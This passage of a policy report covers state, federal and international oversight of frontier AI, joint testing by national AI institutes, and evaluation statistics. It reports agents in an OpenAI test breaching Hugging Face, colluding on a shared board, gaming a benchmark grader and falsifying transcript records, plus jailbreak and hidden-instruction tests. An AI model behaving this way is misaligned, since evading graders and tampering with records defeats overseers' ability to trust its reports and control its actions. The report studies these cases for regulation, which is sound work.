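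Auditors' independence is a concern. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told state senators that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations suggest that the state might assign evaluations to auditors itself. A developer then couldn't pick a lenient auditor, although it would apparently still pay the fees. The breast-implant maker PIP both chose and paid its inspector, so assignment by the state would fix only the first of those problems.

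The most far-reaching proposal would let California officials shut down a model in an emergency. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger passed. The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

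California has none of these powers today. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said he had draft legislation ready and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. If they don't finish in time, the proposals will depend on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

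### Do the states form a network?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. CalMatters describes both states' laws as similar to California's.

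The laws are similar partly because states copy from one another. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act, including its thresholds, closer to SB 53. This is harmonisation in Slaughter's sense, though the states did it through ordinary legislation and have no joint body to keep the texts aligned. If California adopts its proposed 48-hour deadline, New York's deadline will be the longer of the two.

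Attorneys general also act together, but mostly by writing letters. In August 2025, 45 of them, including Bonta, warned 12 AI companies about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). A year later, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, 2026).

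That group included Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. The three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, did not sign, so they were absent from the main joint action on a frontier AI incident. Politics may explain their absence better than any disagreement about the law, since most signatories came from states that vote Republican. California later made some of the same demands in its own suit.

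States have gone to court more often over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of eight states filed suits in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These cases could change how OpenAI designs a chatbot, but they don't enforce rules about catastrophic risk. The states might use the same experts and evidence in later cases that do.

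States show little sign of accepting one another's checks. California's SB 53 has no clause that lets a developer comply by filing in New York. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but the law doesn't mention the authorities of other states. Those authorities can't simply request the reports as public records either, because SB 53 exempts the reports from disclosure. Published documents are easier to share, since officials anywhere can read them. A developer can meet SB 53's duty to report on a new model within a longer document, such as the technical report it already publishes.

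US states copy each other's laws and organise joint letters through a loose network, while each attorney general investigates and sues under their own state's law. The drawbacks are smaller than they would be in Europe because only a few states have frontier AI laws, and those laws are similar. But a state with few experts can't yet rely on California's experts to examine a model for it.

### What the federal government can do

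At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can't fine a company or stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has opened an inquiry into AI developers, can demand documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order. An FTC case would therefore probably be much like California's and centre on misleading statements about safety.

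President Trump's administration has relied mainly on promises from companies. In late September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court just for breaking it. A company that publicly said it followed the accord but didn't might still face a claim for deception.

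On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027. Clayton said in October that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. The Force also said that month that reporting incidents was "not optional", but it named no penalty for failing to report. Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering.

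The US government can influence developers even without penalizing them. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. A developer that wants government contracts has good reason to comply. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company complied.

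### Attempts to override state laws

Federal law overrides state law, so Congress could replace all of these state rules with its own or ban state rules altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but the bill passed without it. Thirty-six attorneys general had objected to the measure in a letter to Congress, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Six of the 15 attorneys general who later wrote to OpenAI had signed that letter, so support for state powers crosses party lines more than the response to Hugging Face might suggest.

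In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In mid-November 2026, Reuters reported that legislators were still debating AI regulation, including a bill to make developers submit their most powerful models for independent security audits. California's SB 53 remained in force, and Governor Newsom was trying to extend it.

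SB 53's drafters expected this fight, so the law gives way wherever federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter if the terms of a Pentagon or intelligence agency contract prevented a company from meeting one of its duties under state law. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on laws that apply to every business, so it might survive even if Congress overrode SB 53, depending on how Congress worded the override. His claims would be much stronger under a ban on state laws "about AI" than under a ban on any state action over how companies develop AI.

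### The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and China

Governments elsewhere have given the officials who oversee AI different amounts of power. The table shows the main body in each of four countries and what it can do about general-purpose models or the services built on them.

| Country | Body | Power | Sanction | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models that developers agree to share | None | None |
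| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Enforces the AI Basic Act and can order a company to stop or correct a violation | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Can demand documents and enter premises |
| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet, with ministries | Studies harmful uses and gives companies guidance | None | None, though companies have a general duty to cooperate |
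| China | Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices | Vets public generative AI services before launch | Warnings, suspension of a service, and fines under other laws | Can make providers explain their training data and algorithms |

The UK has some of the best public-sector testers but no frontier AI law for them to enforce. Its data protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can fine up to 10%. These regulators could fine the company behind a chatbot that misused personal data or spread illegal content, but they couldn't use these powers to make a developer test an unreleased model for cyber capabilities.

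South Korea's position is nearly the reverse. Its AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold close to California's. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, so the ministry has somebody to send its demands to. But the maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

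Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in effect since September 2025, relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The government can investigate a problem and publish what it finds. This may work reasonably well with Japanese companies that care about their standing with ministries, but it seems less likely to dissuade an American developer that has already decided to take a risk.

China has the strongest control over what reaches the public. Before offering a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. It normally applies to the cyberspace office in its province, which reviews the application before the central administration decides. Products that use an already registered model can often follow a simpler provincial procedure. A provincial office may want to help a local company, as Ireland might,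 but the central administration can overrule it. No American body has the same control over state attorneys general.

Chinese officials use these powers. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with thousands of AI apps and other products in a campaign against misuse, many of them for offering services without registration. The campaign shows that it can enforce rules on a large scale, but mostly rules on content and registration. The 2023 rules behind the system don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they might not cover a dangerous failure during internal testing, like the one at OpenAI.

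### The wider pattern

Most countries have even less power over frontier developers than these four. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the UK, South Korea and Japan. In June and July 2026, its researchers read original legal texts for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, and recorded a confirmed absence where a full search found nothing.

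Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, and 11 had provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and just five jurisdictions had more than one provision in every area. About four-fifths of the bodies responsible for applying the rules had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how someone uses an AI system as what the system can do, so officials often can't act until somebody misuses it. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required companies to evaluate the models they developed.

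The researchers count France and Germany separately from the EU, so the 20 cases are not fully independent. They also exclude court rulings, as well as defence and national security rules, which governments often keep secret. Their figures therefore can't show how often a regulator has used its powers, and two countries with identical laws would look the same even if only one had ever investigated a developer.

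## What does the international network of AI institutes do, and could its members accept one another's tests?

If regulators could rely on AI institutes' test results, fewer of them would need to examine every frontier model themselves. An international network of these institutes has tested models jointly three times, and those tests give some idea of how realistic this is.

### The network and its members

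The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments at a summit in Seoul declared they would cooperate on AI safety science. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), members called themselves "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

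The EU's AI Office appears to be the only member that can itself force a developer to hand over information or give access to a model. The other nine test what companies agree to show them. Some of their governments have stronger powers in other bodies, such as South Korea's science ministry, but joining the network gave no institute any new authority. In Slaughter's terms, this is an information network that has begun some harmonisation but doesn't enforce anything.

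The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members confirmed the new name in San Diego and made the UK their coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and public trust was vital to the adoption of AI. Politics probably mattered too, since the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network doesn't seem to have published a budget, so it presumably depends on what each member is willing to spend.

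The network's latest known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. Members had just completed their first guide to good testing practice and plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 to practise working together. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, questions about a passage of text, and general knowledge in 14 languages. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to tell leading models apart. Staff met weekly and recorded each team's choices, such as how it worded prompts and how much randomness it allowed in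 the model's answers.

In February 2025 the network tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and staff from the institutes graded them again by hand. The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable.

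The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a command line to carry out a task. Every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send private data to a stranger. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%.

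The UK led the other strand, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff gave two open models 119 exercises in which an agent has to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. Taking part gave the AI Office useful practice for its own evaluations.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise that the network had published by October 2026. All three exercises therefore used models that are now old, and none examined a frontier model before its release.

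### Why testers can reach different results

The network mainly wanted to improve its methods, so it rarely had several institutes run the same test and compare their scores. Singapore did repeat the language test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the runs consistent enough to analyse only one. Japan and Australia also reran parts of the test on their own systems. But the most detailed figures on disagreement concern graders and settings.

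In the language exercise, the AI grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. They disagreed most often when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal concerns but explained what kind of hair sample would work. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, and the human grader rejected it.

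Agents were harder to grade. Seah and colleagues found that one AI grader disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it, but some AI graders passed it because it hadn't finished the task. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

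The same setting could affect one model and not another. In the hacking strand, raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, cut one model's average score on the easier set of exercises by about 39%. The other model's success rate hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited how varied its output could be. A tester who had copied only the temperature from a colleague's notes could therefore still have got a different score. Neither model was significantly affected by changing the prompt, removing one tool, or doubling the amount of text an agent could process before the testers stopped it, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the units of text that models work with).

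Chance also had a large effect. Each model attempted every exercise ten times. In the easier set of 79 exercises, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 exercises, and the other did so in 45. Two competent testers who each ran the same model once on every exercise could therefore have reported opposite results on about half the set.

Some failures were the testers' fault. In one exercise the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models could often have worked around these problems, and a more capable model might have done so. But a regulator who saw only the final scores might have underestimated the models' hacking ability.

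### Who gets to run the tests

A regulator that wants to judge another country's test needs staff who have run similar tests. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute had done, based on the published reports. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of them, and the reports don't show whether they chose this role or had no alternative.

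Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instructions. The AI graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, has no institute in the network, and Kenya, which had the Kiswahili speakers, had little control over the grading tools. This suggests that a test can look thorough to the institute that designed it and miss problems that are obvious elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that sharing control would have fixed the graders.

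### Common standards and accredited testers

Mutual recognition needs a shared definition of a proper test, and the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide it completed for the Seoul meeting, is a first step towards one. It recommends that testers use the same scoring criteria whenever they compare models, check AI graders against people, and keep full logs. It also recommends that they record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on. Finally, it advises them to set aside some questions for the final score and not look at them while adjusting prompts, because otherwise they may tune the test to the answers.

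The guide covers only tests that software grades automatically, and mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out how to interpret results, try to break safeguards, measure how likely a model is to misbehave, and study whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. For testing agents, it mostly refers readers to other sources. A regulator worried about biological weapons or loss of control would need nearly everything the guide leaves out.

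Others are working on standards too. The EU's code of practice requires companies to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. In the United States, a consortium run by NIST is writing early drafts of AI testing standards for private standards bodies to develop. Even a good common standard would have to allow for differences in law. Vij and colleagues report that Canadian testers found a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* useless as a test of copyright infringement, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

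In other industries, national bodies accredit laboratories by checking that they can carry out particular tests, normally against an international standard called ISO/IEC 17025. Under an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), these national bodies examine one another and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has run a similar arrangement for organisations that certify products, people or management systems. ILAC and the IAF agreed to merge from 2026. Their arrangements make it easier for a regulator to trust a foreign laboratory's report but don't oblige it to accept one.

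A national accreditation body could assess an AI institute or a private testing firm in the same way. It would look for a defined method, a known margin of error and results that match those of other laboratories. Simple question-and-answer tests may be ready for this, but agent tests probably aren't if two AI graders' scores can each differ from people's on more than a third of tasks in some languages. Companies can already have their AI management systems certified under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but this shows only that a company has an organised way of handling risk, not what its models can do.

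Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, an assessment body in a non-EU country may do the work of an EU notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. But notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as AI in medical devices. The Act doesn't require anyone to certify a general-purpose model before sale, so Article 39 would not let the British or American institute approve a frontier model for Europe. The AI Office could presumably use an institute's findings as evidence, but it would have to make the decision itself.

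### What a certificate covers after an update

Suppose an institute finishes testing a model in March, and the developer changes something in May. What changed determines how much of the March result a regulator can still use.

| Change in May | What probably still holds | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Very little, until a quick retest gives similar results | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards |
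| New safeguards, same model | Capability results from tests with the safeguards off | Resistance to misuse |
| New tools, such as a web browser | Results from question-and-answer tests | What the agent can do, and whether hidden instructions can mislead it |
| A different host, or a compressed version | Most results, if a small sample gives the same scores | Anything that differs in the sample |

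A useful certificate would therefore name the model version, safeguards, tools and settings that the institute tested, and list the changes that would invalidate it. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but the original assessment can cover some future changes if the provider describes them in advance. Frontier developers could describe routine changes to safeguards this way. Further training would be harder to cover, because nobody can reliably predict what the model will learn.

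Some results may also become less reassuring as models improve. In the agent exercise, Canadian staff found that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi. A certificate based on the original score would have treated that weakness as a safeguard, even though the staff expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

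### What a second inspection adds

Suppose 100 models each have one serious fault, and a single inspection misses such a fault 30% of the time. The first inspection misses 30 faults. If a second inspection is independent, it misses 30% of those 30, so nine remain undetected. If the second team uses the same method and has the same blind spots, it misses nearly all the faults the first team missed, so close to 30 remain. Most real cases would fall in between. For example, if the second team caught half of the faults the first had missed, 15 would remain.

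Now suppose ten countries have to decide on each model. A full inspection takes ten experts six weeks, or 60 expert-weeks, while reviewing another country's evidence takes six expert-weeks. For simplicity, assume that the reviews find no further faults. These figures are invented to illustrate what regulators gain and lose by relying on each other.

| Arrangement | Expert-weeks per model | Faults missed out of 100 |
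|---|---|---|
| One country inspects, nine review its evidence | 114 | 30 |
| Two inspect with the same method, eight review | 168 | About 30 |
| Two inspect independently, eight review | 168 | 9 |
| All ten inspect with the same method | 600 | About 30 |

If all ten countries would otherwise use the same method, relying on one inspection saves 486 expert-weeks per model and loses almost nothing. Dropping a second team that uses a different method is much less attractive, because it saves only 54 expert-weeks and lets another 21 faults through. Regulators would do best to share most of the work and fund at least one inspection that uses a different method from the first.

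This creates a difficulty for common standards. The more closely institutes follow the same procedure, the easier their results are to compare, but the more likely they are to make the same mistakes. The network's members already share benchmarks and two software tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, so an error in one of these could affect several institutes at once. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends common testing infrastructure because it makes joint work more efficient. Although it does, an institute may need different tools to check another's results independently.

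The network's guide offers a partial solution. Under the guide, scoring should be consistent whenever testers compare models, but they can use different prompts and settings for different models when testing the most a model can do. Institutes could agree on how to score and record a test and still try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their own ways.

### How far to rely on one another now

The best argument for institutes relying on one another's tests is that there are too few experts. If ten teams tested each unreleased model separately, each team would need its own access, and every extra copy of the model's weights, or login to a version without safeguards, gives thieves another target. Developers would have to answer the same questions repeatedly, and might release the model before the last team finished.

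Accepting one another's tests also has risks, because testing methods are immature and institutes can share one another's errors. A country that always relies on others may never train people who could spot a bad test, and the MAX case showed how much damage a home regulator can do when others trust it too much. The country would also depend on another government's continued cooperation. The UK found it couldn't take this for granted when its access to unreleased American models was interrupted in autumn 2026.

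Evidence is also hard to share. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as dangerous biological questions or successful jailbreaks. This is sensible for publication, but a regulator that relied on the result would still need to see some of the withheld material in confidence.

Regulators can trust a finding of danger more readily than a clean result. If a foreign institute reports that a model broke out of its test environment and supplies the logs, another team can try to reproduce the event in much less time than a full inspection would take. A clean result is harder to trust because the testers may have missed something. For example, if one model in five has a serious fault, and inspectors miss it 30% of the time but never raise a false alarm, a model that passes one inspection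 still has a 7% chance of having the fault. After two independent clean inspections, the chance is about 2%.

Members could reasonably start by accepting each other's findings of danger as grounds for investigation, and each other's results on simple capability tests when the logs are complete. They aren't ready to accept a general verdict that a frontier model is safe. The American and British institutes have tried a more modest form of cooperation. When they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they shared results from "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on a version of OpenAI's o1 that set out each institute's methods and findings on biology, hacking and software development. This let readers see where the two had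 worked differently, which a single shared grade would not have shown.

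## What must a regulator be able to inspect, and which regulators can do it?

Testing can show what a model can do, but to check whether its developer obeys the rules, a regulator must also find out who can copy its weights, how staff use the model before release, and whether the developer reports accidents. For each rule, the regulator needs to know what evidence would prove a breach and how much access to the company its staff need to find it.

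Officials can read documents the company hands over, or use the model as any customer would. With deep access, they can also examine the model's inner workings and the company's internal records. On a site visit, they can look at the company's systems for themselves and talk to people the company did not pick.

### From rule to evidence

| Rule | What a regulator needs | What a company could leave out unnoticed |
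|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Documents to see that it exists; deep access, including staff interviews, to see that people follow it | A release that skipped a required step |
| Report serious incidents | Documents first, then deep access to logs | Incidents it never looked for or judged too minor |
| Stay within a training-compute threshold | Deep access to training records, checked against cloud bills | Computing bought from another provider, or used on an earlier model |
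| Test for dangerous capabilities | Deep access, including a version without safeguards | A half-hearted attempt, or tools the testers never gave the model |
| Keep safeguards effective | Ordinary use for what customers see; deep access for monitoring | Alerts that nobody answered, or a later change |
| Secure the model weights | A site visit and a security test | Old accounts that still work, or a theft nobody noticed |
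| Control internal use | Deep access to usage logs, and a site visit | An entire model that the public has never seen |

A company can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's breach, and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If a regulator had asked for a list of such incidents in early July, Anthropic could have answered honestly and still left out all three.

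A company can also decide that an incident isn't serious enough to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The EU's AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best way to learn of incidents that companies don't disclose.

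Security is hard to judge from documents because a company can describe its defences honestly and still be wrong about them. The agents that gained administrator-level access inside OpenAI also reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An inspector who had read only OpenAI's security policy would probably have missed that weakness. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office has no express power to enter a developer's premises to investigate a model, though the Commission reserves the right to interview staff.

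Developers' internal use of their own models is the hardest use to see from outside. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July breach was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. No customer could have tested it. California regularly receives developer-written summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Counting the computing power

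Laws in the EU and California identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, a figure that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, a revoked American reporting rule and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none had an independent technical way to check such figures.

Cloud providers could help now, because their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But one provider's records don't cover computing the customer did elsewhere, including in its own data centre. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of experiments, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who tries to disguise the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing job but can't by themselves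 distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

A meter built into the chip would be more reliable, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to include it. Until then, a regulator has to compare the training records with bills, chip purchases and what staff remember.

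Even an accurate count of training operations can understate what a model can do, because a developer can make up for less training by letting the model do more computing each time it runs. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another. The second model would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds. This probably matters more for smaller companies that build on the biggest developers' work than for those developers themselves, whose best models are likely to be over any threshold.

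### How a model evaluation works

Suppose a law requires a developer to test whether its model could carry out serious cyberattacks. The testers first decide what counts as dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended system without human help. They then build tasks with results they can check. In ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof.

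Next they choose which version of the model to test. To learn the most it can do, they usually switch off the filters that block harmful requests, as OpenAI did in July. They also try to draw out the model's abilities ("elicitation") by varying the instructions, supplying tools and allowing more time, and they may give the model extra training on similar tasks.

Evaluators run each task many times, usually grade the results with software, and check some of the transcripts for cheating and broken tasks. They then compare the results with a standard, such as what a skilled human attacker could do, and someone decides whether the model is too dangerous to release.

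A flawed test can produce wrong scores. By its creators' estimate, 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be attacked through the specified weakness, so failing those tasks doesn't measure a model's ability. Scores can also be too high. In July, agents worked out within hours how to produce the hidden text without carrying out the attack, so a grader that checked only for the text would have credited them with skills they had not shown.

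### Why a clean result is weak evidence

When a model fails to carry out an attack, the testers may not have tried hard enough. A model's performance depends partly on the computing it uses while running and on the software around it, so a regulator with a small budget may see less of what the model can do than a criminal with a large one. In the July breach, some agents could run for days. They also cooperated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. A standard test runs each agent alone, so it would have missed this.

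Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The agents in the July breach had identified their task as a benchmark and had read the academic paper about it. They wrongly inferred that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20% of the agents investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, though only in small trials. The target was the automatic grader, and the agents showed no sign of trying to fool people. Even so, a regulator who relies on transcripts now has to ask whether the model could have altered them.

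Test results also depend on which version of a model the regulator examines. CyberScoop reports that, after the breach, OpenAI found a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A regulator who tested only the consumer product could therefore have found very little wrong with a model that was dangerous in OpenAI's own test environment. A company could also submit a safer version for inspection than the one it sells. *Beyond Training* lists false claims about which model is running among the threats that inspectors have to plan for. Inspectors could guard against this by buying access anonymously and comparing the public model's answers with those of the version they inspected.

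### How many clean runs are enough?

Even a perfect test can't rule out rare failures, because they may not occur during testing. If a model fails dangerously in a proportion *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to just under 5% after 3,000 runs. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

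The rule of three estimates how many runs without a failure a tester needs by dividing three by the claimed failure rate. Showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one failure occurs, the tester needs more runs to support the same claim. For a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs, the total rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700, with no second failure.

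A popular agent could easily run a million times a day, so even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs would mean 100 failures a day.

Serious failures can be rare. The three incidents in Anthropic's review amounted to about 1 in 47,000 runs, if each incident was a single run. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

The arithmetic also assumes that test runs are independent of one another, which they rarely are. Testers repeat the same few tasks, often with similar wording and the same software, so a model that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. Statisticians can roughly correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and *r* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table shows how many independent runs 3,000 clean runs are equivalent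 to in three invented cases.

| How the testers made up 3,000 runs | Likeness of repeats (*r*) | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate they can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different tasks | Not applicable | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 tasks, 30 times each | 0.1 | About 770 | About 1 in 260 |
| 100 tasks, 30 times each | 1 | 100 | About 1 in 33 |

In the Hugging Face breach, the runs affected one another directly. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server return data it shouldn't have, and another confirmed that it worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. It would be misleading to count these as hundreds of separate failures, or the uneventful runs beforehand as hundreds of separate successes.

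More runs can't make up for badly chosen tasks either. Thirty thousand clean runs on cyber exercises are weak evidence of how the model will handle a company's payroll.

### What outside investigators saw after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents had behaved, and the three agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the evidence, which they estimate used about $400,000 in credits.

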